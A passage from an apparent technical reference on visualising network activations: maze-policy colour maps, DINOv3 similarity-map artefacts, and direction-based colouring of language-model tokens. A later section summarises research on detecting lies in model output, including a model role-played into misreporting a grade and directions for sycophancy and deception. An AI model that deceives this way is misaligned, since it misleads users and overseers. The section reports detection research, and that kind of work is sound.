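Since the clusters had dissolved, Trim developed rgb-projection and a second tool, the hyperbrush, and applied both to the maze solver from the input up to the fully connected layer near the output. The hyperbrush uses position in activation space instead of direction. The user picks a colour and clicks a pixel, and the program paints every pixel, anywhere in the maze, whose activation vector lies within a certain radius of the clicked pixel's. By clicking several pixels, the user can colour a curved or branching group of points that no single direction would pick out.

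In the earlier five-pixel example, a dab of radius 4 on the background pixel a = (1, 0, 2) would also paint p₁, which is 3.3 away, but not the object pixel b, which is 5 away, or p₃, which is 7 away. On the projection map from a to b, a and p₃ had the same colour. The hyperbrush avoids that kind of mistake because it uses all the channels, but this also makes it sensitive to channels unrelated to what the user is looking for. The radius is also hard to set in a large layer. In the 128-channel example above, a radius of 12 would paint almost nothing except the clicked pixel, and a radius of 20 would paint the whole maze.

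Trim thought it was harder to fool oneself with rgb-projection, because it colours all the pixels at once, but found the hyperbrush more flexible and precise. Trim also called the hyperbrush pictures extreme simplifications, since each colour covers distinct places in activation space. In the pictures, the network seemed to simplify the maze gradually, "melting" dead ends and bends, but Trim judged the results too subjective to support a firm conclusion. That seems right, since the cluster maps came from one maze and a hyperbrush picture depends on where the user dabbed. The cheese did not appear, although other researchers had already located it in the same network.

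### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues had found it a year earlier using only plain images of single channels. They examined the same halfway layer (the sum, resadd) and compared how its channels responded to one maze when the cheese was in different places. In channel 55, a patch of positive values moved with the cheese. They identified by eye 11 channels, out of 128, that behaved this way.

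The researchers found this pattern by looking at 128 pictures, so they tested it by swapping activations between mazes. They ran the network on maze A up to this layer, replaced the values of the 11 channels with those from maze B, and let the network finish its computation. If the 11 channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls are. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese in maze A had moved to its position in maze B.

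Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the swap changed that action in 11% of cases. The difference is strong evidence that the channels encode the cheese's position, and the 11% shows that they also encode something else.

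A smaller experiment on 30 mazes adds a control and measures the average change in action probabilities over all the free squares of a maze. The numbers are much lower because most of those squares are not forks.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

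Moving the cheese changes the effect of the cheese-tracking channels but not of the others, as expected. But about 70% of the cheese-tracking channels' effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remains even when the cheese stays in place. Mini and colleagues concede that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they happened to select channels with a large influence on the mouse in general.

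*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its channels are similarly easy to read. Some of them each stand for one direction, and a high activation at a square means that the player will push a box from there in that direction.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini and colleagues also changed activations by hand. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This value, which they had tuned by hand on one maze, is much larger than the channel's normal values of about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. The farther a target was from the path to the top-right corner, the less likely the mouse was to go there.

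To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the path to a target, so that long paths are not at a disadvantage. On 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all targets was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, by +1.0 each. The difference compounds along a path. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of walking ten steps without deviating, compared with 2.6% at 0.695.

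Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese besides these 11 channels. Trim suggests instead that the network might track the cheese only through these channels but has already discarded parts of the maze by this layer, so an edit here would come too late to restore the route to the target. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

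Their other intervention is the closest to the directions in this reference. They ran the same maze with and without cheese and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a "cheese vector" for the whole layer. Subtracting this vector while the mouse moved through the maze made it largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not change how often the mouse went for the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. It therefore seems to represent "there is cheese here" rather than a general desire for cheese. Subtracting it mostly has the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze.

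The last convolutional layer has a different kind of channel, which is easy to mislabel. The project write-up *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* compares pairs of mazes that differ by one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. The total activation of channel 121 was about 36 when the way to the cheese was up, and at most about 10 otherwise. In mazes like those used in training, a high total means the cheese is almost certainly up, so a user who saw only such mazes would label the channel "cheese is up".

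The label fails when the cheese is outside the training region. Channel 73 is the equivalent of channel 121 for moving right. In such mazes, when channel 73 had a high total, the mouse went right at the fork 98% of the time, but the cheese was to the right only 33% of the time. "Go right" is therefore the better label. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse found it 40% of the time normally and 52% of the time with channel 121 set to zero, as expected if the channel was pushing the mouse up towards the wrong corner.

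### Why the colour maps missed the cheese

Trim considered the possibility that the network does not store the position of the cheese at this depth. The swaps and edits by Mini and colleagues show that the halfway layer does store it, so the colour maps missed it. Projection can show the cheese's position, since the image of channel 55 is itself a projection map and shows the cheese clearly.

The cheese takes up very little of the layer. A maze square is 0.64 of a pixel wide on the 16 by 16 grid. Suppose the cheese raises the 11 channels by 0.8 each at four pixels, and all 128 channels otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 0.8 is the typical difference in channel 55, and the other figures are guesses. The cheese then accounts for about 1% of the variance in the layer. The typical distance between activations is 4.8 for two ordinary pixels and 5.5 for an ordinary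 pixel and a cheese pixel. If a hyperbrush dab on one cheese pixel were wide enough to reach the other three, it would also paint dozens of unrelated pixels. The same problem would affect a clustering algorithm.

The small share of variance and the small number of pixels can explain why the clusters and the hyperbrush failed, but not why rgb-projection failed. Along the direction in which the cheese raises the 11 channels, a cheese pixel would score 0.8 × √11 = 2.7 above the average. That is nine times the standard deviation of the other pixels, so cheese pixels would be the brightest on the map.

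For rgb-projection, the choice of reference pixels matters most. If neither pixel in a pair is on the cheese, the line between them has a typical cosine of 0.09 with the cheese direction, and the cheese shifts a pixel's score by about 0.2, less than the random variation of 0.3. If one is on the cheese and the other is an ordinary pixel, the cosine rises to about 0.5 and the shift to 1.3, which should be visible. Trim's write-up does not list the reference pixels, so it isn't clear whether any pair included the cheese.

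Even a user who did click on the cheese would have trouble telling from a single maze whether the cheese caused the bright patch around the clicked pixel. The walls there or the position in the grid could equally have caused it. Mini and colleagues could tell the difference because they moved the cheese and saw the patch move with it. Moving the cheese was probably more important than looking at single channels, since Trim and Grayston also looked at single channels and found none that tracked the cheese. That comparison is imperfect, however, because they looked at a different, nearby layer.

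In a related network, the cheese is easy to detect with the right references. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained linear classifiers on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without any. The classifiers on the output of every residual block scored at least 99.88% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheese and false alarms. The task is easy, since a classifier on the first convolutional layer did just as well.

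Each classifier had a separate weight for every channel at every position. If a single direction in channel space had been enough, the weights would have followed one pattern across the channels, scaled up or down from position to position. The strongest pattern accounted for only 30% of the variance in the weights, and it took 16 patterns to reach 90%. Some of this spread will be noise from training, but the result suggests that a map along one direction may capture only part of what the network represents about the cheese.

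The same experiment makes the uncertainty about the layer's name more serious. When the classifiers used intermediate results from inside the residual blocks, before the network adds them to the input, their F1 scores were between 0% and 69%. In that network, information about the cheese's position passes mainly through the connections that bypass each block. The two networks have different architectures, so the figures may not carry over, but if Trim and Grayston's pictures show conv1, they may show activations in which the cheese's position is much harder to detect.

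A direct test would take little compute. The user could run several mazes with and without the cheese, record the activations of the halfway layer (resadd) at the pixel over the cheese, and average the difference in each of the 128 channels across the mazes. This average, scaled to length one, is a direction for a projection map. The map should have a bright patch at the cheese in every new maze, even when the cheese is in a different place.

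## Similarity maps from a selected image patch

With large image models, people mostly use a simpler map than those tried on the maze. The user clicks one patch of a photograph, and the program colours every other patch by its cosine similarity to the clicked one.

Computing the similarity map for a selected patch in the largest DINOv3 photograph mentioned earlier, which has 65,536 patches with 4,096 coordinates each, requires about 270 million multiplications. A computer does this in well under a second, so the user can try one patch after another.

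This is the single-reference method, so there is no second reference to narrow down which property of the patch the user means, and everything encoded in the patch's vector affects the similarity score. Clicking on a dog's ear may highlight other ears, the whole dog or anything brown. In some models, it also highlights whatever is in the same part of the picture.

### How DINOv3 uses the maps

Meta trained DINOv3, a family of vision transformers, on well over a billion unlabelled images. Near the start of their paper, Siméoni and colleagues present similarity maps with a red cross on each clicked patch, and ask readers whether they agree with the similarities shown. A few chosen photographs aren't enough to judge the model by, but the researchers also used the maps to diagnose a problem in training.

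After 200,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter model, the maps were smooth and well localised. From 600,000 steps on, more and more irrelevant patches had a high similarity to the clicked one. Accuracy at classifying whole images kept rising throughout, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. Performance at segmentation (labelling each part of an image) got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

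The likely cause involves the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues found that the patches grew more similar to this token as training went on. Patches that all contain the same summary resemble each other whatever they depict. Suppose the local parts of two patch vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the same vector of length g to both, at right angles to the local parts, raises their cosine similarity to g² / (1 + g²), which is 0.2 for g = 0.5 and 0.5 for g = 1.

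The researchers' remedy, Gram anchoring, adds a term to the training objective:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

The rows of X_S are the patch vectors of the model in training, scaled to length one. X_G contains the vectors that an earlier copy of the model, the Gram teacher, computes for the same image. Multiplying a matrix by its transpose gives the dot products of all pairs of rows, so row i of X_S X_Sᵀ is the similarity map for a click on patch i. The term L adds up the squared differences between all the similarity maps of the two models. An image 256 pixels square has 256 patches, so it has 256 maps of 256 values each. Rotating all the model's vectors together would not change L, so the model can keep learning as long as the similarities stay close to the teacher's.

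Siméoni and colleagues switched this on after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. It improved further when they gave the teacher images at twice the resolution and shrank its output to the original grid, which smooths the maps.

| Training | Image classification (ImageNet) | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
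| Teacher at normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Teacher at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area they cover together, averaged over classes. The teachers in the table came from training step 200,000. A teacher from step 1,000,000 worked less well because its own maps were already noisy.

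The paper also shows similarity maps before and after the repair, and the later ones are much cleaner. The maps are weak evidence on their own, since Gram anchoring trains them directly. The segmentation and depth scores are better evidence because Gram anchoring doesn't train for either task.

### Searching a whole dataset

The same comparison works across images. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) describes a tool that lets the user highlight a region of any shape and finds the most similar regions in a dataset. Suppose the region covers 3 by 2 squares of a layer with 128 channels. The program weights each square's activation vector by how much of the square the user highlighted, then joins the six vectors into a list of 768 numbers. It slides the same mask over every image in the dataset, makes a list at each position and ranks these lists by their cosine similarity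 to the original. Unlike the mean of the region's vectors, the list preserves the arrangement of the parts, so an eye above a mouth does not match the same parts in reverse order.

The paper's most careful example uses a network that diagnoses chest X-rays. One search started from the heart of a patient with an enlarged heart, and another started from the same patient's lung. The top five results of the two searches differed only slightly, but the scores across the whole dataset showed a difference. In the heart search, patients with enlarged hearts tended to score higher than patients without, while in the lung search the two groups had virtually the same distribution. The lung search serves as a control. Without it and the full distributions, the top five results from either search would have looked like a finding.

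In photographs from wildlife cameras, Ulrich and Fong found that patches showing an animal matched the same kind of animal at other locations with similarities of around 0.9. When they searched from a patch of background, only images from the same camera location scored above 0.7. They also compared a classifier before and after other researchers edited its weights to treat snow like asphalt. A search from snowy ground returned snow and ice before the edit, and asphalt and cars after it.

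A good match doesn't mean that the network learned the category the user has in mind. For example, one network matched a face to other faces even though its training images contained no people. Ulrich and Fong call their tool qualitative and advise pairing it with quantitative analysis.

### A reference on the left lights up the left

Comparing patches across images also exposed a flaw in DINOv3. Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues describe it in *INSID3* (2026), which concerns a task called in-context segmentation. The user marks an object in one image, and the program has to outline the same kind of object in another. The first step is to average the marked patches into a prototype:

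p = (1/|R|) Σ xⱼ, summed over the patches j in the marked region R

Each patch yᵢ of the second image then gets the score

sim(i) = yᵢ · p

The resulting maps highlighted the right objects, but they also highlighted patches in the same position as the reference patch, whatever they contained. A reference patch on the left of one image produced a bright area on the left of unrelated images, usually over plain background.

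A simple model explains why the background is affected most. Suppose each patch vector is the sum of a content part and a position part of length 0.5, at right angles to each other. Patches in the same place have the same position part, while patches on opposite sides of the image have position parts at right angles to each other. The reference patch has a content part of length 1.

| Patch in the second image | Length of content part | Cosine with the reference | After removing position |
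|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of object, opposite side | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Loosely similar object, opposite side | 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated object, same place | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Blank wall, same place | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0 |

The blank wall has little content, so position makes up most of its vector. It therefore ranks above the loosely similar object, even though it shares only its position in the picture with the reference. A clear match still ranks highest, so the maps can look right at first glance.

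### Subtracting position

Cuttano and colleagues remove the position part without retraining the model. They pass an image of pure random noise through DINOv3. It contains no objects, so any regular pattern in its patch vectors should come from position. They stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition:

F_noise = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are directions in activation space. The first is the direction along which the squared projection scores of the noise patches add up to the most. Each later one does the same among the directions at right angles to those before it. The first s of them become the columns of a matrix B and span the estimated positional subspace. The correction is

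x̃ = x − B Bᵀ x = x − (x · b₁)b₁ − … − (x · bₛ)bₛ

The program computes a patch's projection score along each positional direction and subtracts that multiple of the direction. The result lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of all vectors at right angles to the positional subspace. The user computes B once and can then correct each image with a single matrix multiplication.

Cuttano and colleagues set s to 500, so the correction discards almost half of the large DINOv3 model's 1,024 dimensions per patch. A smooth code for position can take up many directions, but the 500 probably also include other responses to noise. As s increased, segmentation scores improved over a wide range, levelled off, and eventually fell.

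Other systems have adopted the correction. *DINO-KNN* (2026) uses one B for all images and datasets, and scales the patch vectors back to length one after the projection. *Lens* (2026) estimates the subspace from an image of constant colour and uses it to search a large collection of satellite images. The correction must be the same for every image, because the program stores all the patch vectors in advance.

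### What the correction gains

The main test uses SPair-71k, a set of image pairs with corresponding points marked in both images. For each point in the first image, the program picks the most similar patch in the second. The score is the percentage of points whose match is within a normalised distance T of the correct point.

| Model | T = 0.05 | T = 0.10 | T = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
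| DINOv3 Base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | 66.8 → 67.1 |

The largest gain is 6.6 points, for the Base model at the loosest tolerance, where the correction brings it level with the uncorrected Large model. The Large model gains 0.9 to 2.2 points.

*INSID3* also compares ways of removing the bias by testing them on segmentation of everyday photographs. Without correction, the score was 54.5. Averaging the features of 4 flipped or distorted copies of each image gave 55.7, and 12 copies gave 56.5, but the model must process each copy separately. The projection gave 57.6 with a subspace estimated from one noise image. Estimating the subspace from 5 or 10 images with little content, such as plain black and smooth gradients, gave 57.7, so one noise image is enough.

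The correction removes so many dimensions that it could also remove meaning. To check this, Cuttano and colleagues reduced the patch vectors to their leading principal components and repeated the matching test. With 32 components, the corrected features scored 7.8 points higher than the originals. Position had evidently taken up some of the leading components, so principal-component colour maps of this model also need careful interpretation. The discarded directions were not needed for matching objects, but they may help with other tasks. The researchers point out, for example, that knowing a patch's position helps to recognise sky.

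They keep the original features when comparing patches within one image, because neighbouring patches often belong to the same object and a shared position part helps to group them. Their method groups the patches of the second image using the original features, then uses the corrected features to find the group most similar to the prototype. Finally, it adds other groups that score well on both kinds of similarity.

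In single-image maps too, patches near the clicked one score higher partly because they are near it, so some of the neat localisation in a DINOv3 map may come from position rather than from what the patches depict. Remaking the map with corrected features would show how much.

### Why DINOv2 shows less of it

The artefact is mostly absent from the maps of DINOv2, the previous model in the series, and the correction adds only 0.3 points. Cuttano and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring causes the artefact. By holding the similarities between patches steady, it may also have strengthened similarities that come from position, especially where an image has little content. They add that differences in how the two models encode position may contribute.

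Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, emphasise the position encoding more. A transformer has no built-in information about where its patches are, so its designers have to supply it. DINOv2 adds a learned position vector to each patch once, before the first layer. DINOv3 instead rotates the attention queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a patch's coordinates from single channels at each layer. In DINOv2, many channels were related to position in early layers and fewer in later ones, whereas in DINOv3 the relation grew stronger with depth. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which applies DINOv3 to microscope images, also found a stronger bias in later layers.

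Neither explanation is certain. The bias in these studies appears in the smaller DINOv3 models, which Siméoni and colleagues trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model without using Gram anchoring again. If Gram anchoring causes the bias, the smaller models must have learned the bias from the larger one. The rotating encoding is not enough on its own to cause it, because EVA02 also uses that encoding and almost no position information could be read from its output.

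The probes recovered position easily from both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which seems to contradict the maps. Using all channels on images of pure noise, they reached an R² of 0.98 for DINOv3 and 0.89 for DINOv2, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The two methods can differ because a probe can find a component that makes up a tiny part of the vector, whereas cosine similarity weights each component by its size. If the position part in the table above had length 0.1 instead of 0.5, a probe could still find it, but an unrelated object in the same place would score 0.01 instead of 0.20.

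Setting the four most positional channels of DINOv2 to zero barely lowered the R² on noise, from 0.89 to 0.88, so the positional information extends beyond a few channels. Pawlowsky and colleagues then retrained both models with an encoding that depends only on the distance between patches. This removed nearly all the readable positional information on noise and microscope images, and the retrained DINOv2 segmented ordinary photographs about as well as before. It did worse on large objects in enlarged images, where its features followed local colour and texture instead of the object.

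### Background patches with other jobs

An older artefact occurs when a patch's activation vector stops representing that patch's part of the image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the patches in the largest DINOv2 model had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These long vectors appeared from around layer 15 of 40, mostly in uniform background where a patch closely resembles its neighbours.

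Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patches to find out what these long vectors contained. The classifiers predicted a patch's position correctly 23% of the time from a long vector and 42% of the time from a normal one. They predicted the model of an aircraft in the photograph correctly 79% of the time from long vectors and 17% of the time from normal ones. The network had apparently reused redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A user who clicks on such a patch in an empty sky may therefore get a map that has little to do with sky.

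They added registers, the extra vectors that DINOv3 later adopted, and the long patch vectors disappeared. A method that finds objects from DINOv2 features without labels then succeeded on 55% of the images in one dataset, up from 35%, though adding registers to another model, OpenCLIP, made the method's results slightly worse. Registers have since become common, and *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the vision transformer, includes four by default.

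*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes a training-free fix for models without registers. It traces the long vectors in OpenCLIP to fewer than ten neurons. Moving their activity to an extra blank token removed the long vectors from the patches and preserved the model's accuracy. Setting the neurons to zero instead lowered accuracy by about 20%, so the model does need to store this information somewhere.

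Model size does not reliably predict which models are affected. Among the DINOv2 models, Darcet and colleagues found long vectors only in the three largest sizes. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 but also found long vectors in several small models of other families. Users can easily check a model by mapping the lengths of its patch vectors before making any similarity map.

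However, a patch vector can have a normal length and still not describe its own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) made similarity maps with the class token as the reference and checked whether the brightest patch fell on the labelled object. It did in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer. Adding registers removed the long vectors, but the figure was 41.5%. A convolutional network, with its average activation vector as the reference, reached 68.4%. Shi and colleagues argue that training on whole-image labels encourages a transformer to spread information about the object into the background patches, which are more numerous. DINOv3's maps were noisy in a similar way, since its patch vectors drifted towards the class token while their lengths stayed normal.

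### Trying the reference where it should find nothing

The positional artefact is hard to see on the image the user clicked, because patches near the reference often do show the same thing. It becomes obvious on an image that contains nothing like the reference. The user scores every patch of such an image with the clicked patch's vector and colours the result on the same scale as the original map. A bright area in the same place as the click suggests position. If the area stays there when the image is mirrored, that helps to confirm it, since a match based on content would move to the other side.

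One unrelated photograph may happen to contain something similar in the same place, so using several is better. *AutoRASOR* averages similarity maps over 45 microscope images, once with a reference patch at the edge and once with one in the centre. The first average shows high similarity along the edges and the second in the middle, even though the images are fairly uniform textures, so each average should be nearly flat outside the reference patch.

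A noise image has no content to compete with position, so it makes the test most sensitive but also exaggerates the problem. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that position was generally easier to read from noise and microscope images than from photographs of everyday textures. If the map shows a bright area on noise but stays flat on a dozen unrelated photographs from the user's collection, position probably has little effect on that collection's maps.

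## Colouring text by a chosen direction in language models

The same procedure works on text, with tokens in place of pixels and contrasting texts as references. Since a language model has a vector for every token at every layer, another common visualization is a grid with tokens on one axis and layers on the other.

In most language models, a token's vector can hold information only from that token and the ones before it. In "The film was great until it started", the word "great" therefore gets the same colour as it would in sincere praise that began with the same words. A reader who has seen the whole sentence can easily forget this.

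### The honesty scans of 2023

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, coloured text to detect lies. They put true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, cut each statement off after every token in turn, and recorded the activation vector at the cut. Subtracting the two vectors in each pair gave a set of differences, and the first principal component of these became the direction. (They reversed the sign of every second difference. Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, which would otherwise have removed the part that all the differences share.)

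The direction separated the two instructions in over 90% of held-out examples. Zou and colleagues then drew grids of the first 40 tokens of a reply at every layer. The grid for a reply that falsely denied a killing showed clearly more dishonesty than the grid for one that admitted copying homework.

To colour text, Zou and colleagues added up each token's scores from the middle 20 layers. In one example, the model plays a student who has to tell a teacher about a D− grade. The colour was stronger when the model, under added pressure, gave the grade as a B+ than when it gave the true grade. But the detector also flagged "say that I did better" in an answer that only mentioned the temptation to lie. A similar direction for immorality coloured the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage, perhaps because the phrase often appears alongside immoral acts. They left a full evaluation to later work.

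### From short stories to red and blue tokens

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in enough detail to follow every step. The researchers looked for directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The topics were the same for every emotion, so differences in topic largely cancel.

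For each story, they averaged the activation vectors of all tokens from the 50th onwards, since the emotion may not be apparent before then. Averaging over the stories gave a mean mₑ for each emotion e, and subtracting the mean of all the emotions gave the vector

vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171

The vector for "sad" thus points from emotional stories in general towards sad ones.

These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the top principal components that explained half of the variance, and subtracted each vector's projection onto them. The same operation removes position from image patches, but here it is applied to the direction instead of the activations. With dot products, both versions give the same scores. The subtraction smoothed out some of the fluctuation from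 token to token, but the main findings held without it.

For most results they used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. To colour a transcript, they divided the scores by the 99th percentile of their absolute values, taken over all the emotions, and ran the colours from blue at −1 to red at 1. In one transcript, a user asks about a contract that they say is attached but isn't. The "surprised" map is pale on the user's message and red on the part of the model's reasoning about the missing file.

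All the emotions in a transcript share one colour scale, so a reader can compare the colours for "desperate" and "happy" in the same passage, but not colours from different transcripts.

Other researchers have used existing data or other models. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) takes 7,417 labelled examples from the GoEmotions dataset and compares the mean for each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven means. It uses a validation set to choose the layer for each model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeats part of the Anthropic study on a Gemma model and lists the words that each direction promotes most in the output. For "proud", these were "proud", "proudly", "prou", "proudest" and "beaming". Such a list helps justify a direction's name, but it doesn't show that the direction colours the right words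 in a text.

### Grids of tokens and layers

Sofroniew and colleagues also made grids showing the difference between two prompts that differ only in a word or a number. In one pair, a user says that things in a ten-year marriage have been really "hard" or really "good", then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the "happy" scores differ mainly at "hard" and "good". In the late layers, they also differ on the identical words about the party, most of all at "throwing", and strongly at the colon just before the model's reply.

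The word "throwing" has little to do with happiness, but its vector differs because later layers have brought in information from earlier in the sentence. A colour shows where the network holds information, and that position may be several words after the word that supplied it.

In another pair of prompts, the user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and feeling great. The early layers show no systematic difference at the digit. In the late layers, the "terrified" score is higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the colon. The prompts differ by one digit and both are worded cheerfully, so a direction that only detected frightening words could not produce this result.

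### Character traits, roles and lies

*Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to character traits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model answers questions under instructions that either encourage or discourage the trait, and the direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of responses. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that these directions can detect shifts in behaviour caused by further training.

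Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the recipe to 53 traits in two models. For the trait "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any positive examples, so one group was empty and no direction could be computed. Zeng and colleagues had a language model rate trait expression from 0 to 100 in text generated while they were adding the direction to the activations. The ratings therefore measure how the direction affects the output, not how accurately it scores ordinary text.

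*Neural Transparency* (2025), which presents an interface that shows users such scores, checks them more directly. It used a language model to write system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, for five levels of each trait. The scores rose roughly linearly with the level. But these are the levels requested in the prompts, and a model may not behave as instructed.

Lu and colleagues used roles instead of traits. They had three models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, each with five system prompts and 240 questions. A language model judged how fully each response stayed in role, and they discarded the responses that failed. They averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get the role vectors. The Assistant Axis is the mean for the model's normal behaviour minus the mean of the role vectors. They plotted the average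 score on this axis for each turn of a conversation to see whether the model was drifting from its usual character.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used the difference between honest and deceptive roles as a lie detector. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when not under pressure to lie. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reused the honest and dishonest instructions from 2023, with 306 true facts and a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

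The table below compares results from these studies. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Blissful" (Sofroniew and colleagues) | the model's preferences among 64 activities | r = 0.71 |
| "Hostile" (Sofroniew and colleagues) | the same preferences | r = −0.74 |
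| Emotions at the colon before a reply (Sofroniew and colleagues) | average emotion scores in the reply | r = 0.87 |
| Distance from the Assistant end (Lu and colleagues) | rate of harmful answers in the next turn | r = 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Deceptive minus honest roles (Al Zami and colleagues) | labelled lies, averaged over datasets | AUROC 0.90 on Llama and Gemma, 0.76 on Mistral, 0.44 on Qwen |
| Deceptive minus honest instructions (Bajwa and Poesio) | labels on held-out facts | AUROC 1.00 |
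| The same | labels on role-played lies | AUROC 0.65 to 0.71 |

"Blissful" and "hostile" are two examples out of 171 emotions, which calls for some caution. But with 64 activities, even the largest of 171 chance correlations would usually be only about 0.35. The 0.87 is less informative than it looks. It compares two sets of scores along the same directions, for only eight prompts, so it shows that the scores carry over into the reply, not that they are correct. (For the punctuation at the end of the user's message, the correlation was 0.59.)

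The correlation for the Assistant Axis leaves 73% to 85% of the variation in harmful answers unexplained. The roles "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance along the axis therefore measures how unusual a character is more than how dangerous it is.

On Qwen, the role direction ranked honest answers slightly above lies on average. Al Zami and colleagues suspected that Qwen had played the roles badly. New prompts raised the share of responses fully in role from 28% to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than an ordinary classifier, and the researchers don't know why.

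### First tokens and punctuation

The first token in a coloured text is often the brightest, whatever the text is about. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces this to massive activations, which are values in a few channels that can be several orders of magnitude larger than usual. They occur in only a few tokens, typically the first one and sometimes delimiters such as full stops and newlines. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds these values and the 62nd cancels them, so they are present in nearly all the layers a user might colour.

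The affected channels keep almost the same ratios to each other, so these tokens have nearly the same vector in every text. Even a direction with only small components in these channels gives these tokens an extreme score. For example, a channel with a value of 1,000 adds 10 to the score if the direction's component in that channel is 0.01.

Subtracting the average score at each position corrects for this. For example, suppose a direction runs from neutral to sad texts, and the user colours the five tokens of "The dog has died." Also suppose the averages come from several hundred neutral five-token sentences, all ending in a full stop. The minimum-to-maximum rule sets the shades of red.

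| Token | Score | Average at this position | Difference | Red before | Red after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 8.0 | 8.2 | −0.2 | 255 | 0 |
| dog | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 18 | 44 |
| has | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 11 |
| died | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 73 | 255 |
| . | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 109 | 67 |

Before the subtraction, "The" looks like the saddest word, followed by the full stop. Afterwards, "died" stands out, and "The" is slightly less sad than the average first word.

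The scores depend on the comparison sentences. If those sentences had all reported deaths, with the verb in fourth place, the average at that position would have been about 3, and "died" would have come out near zero after subtraction. In longer texts, full stops can appear anywhere, so it is better to subtract an average taken over full stops at all positions, though the first token still needs its own average.

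Extreme values can also depend on whether the program adds the special token that marks the start of a text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found them in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the input began with this token. In the Gemma 3 models they appeared either way, but were much smaller without it. Two programs can therefore colour the same sentence differently if only one of them adds the token.

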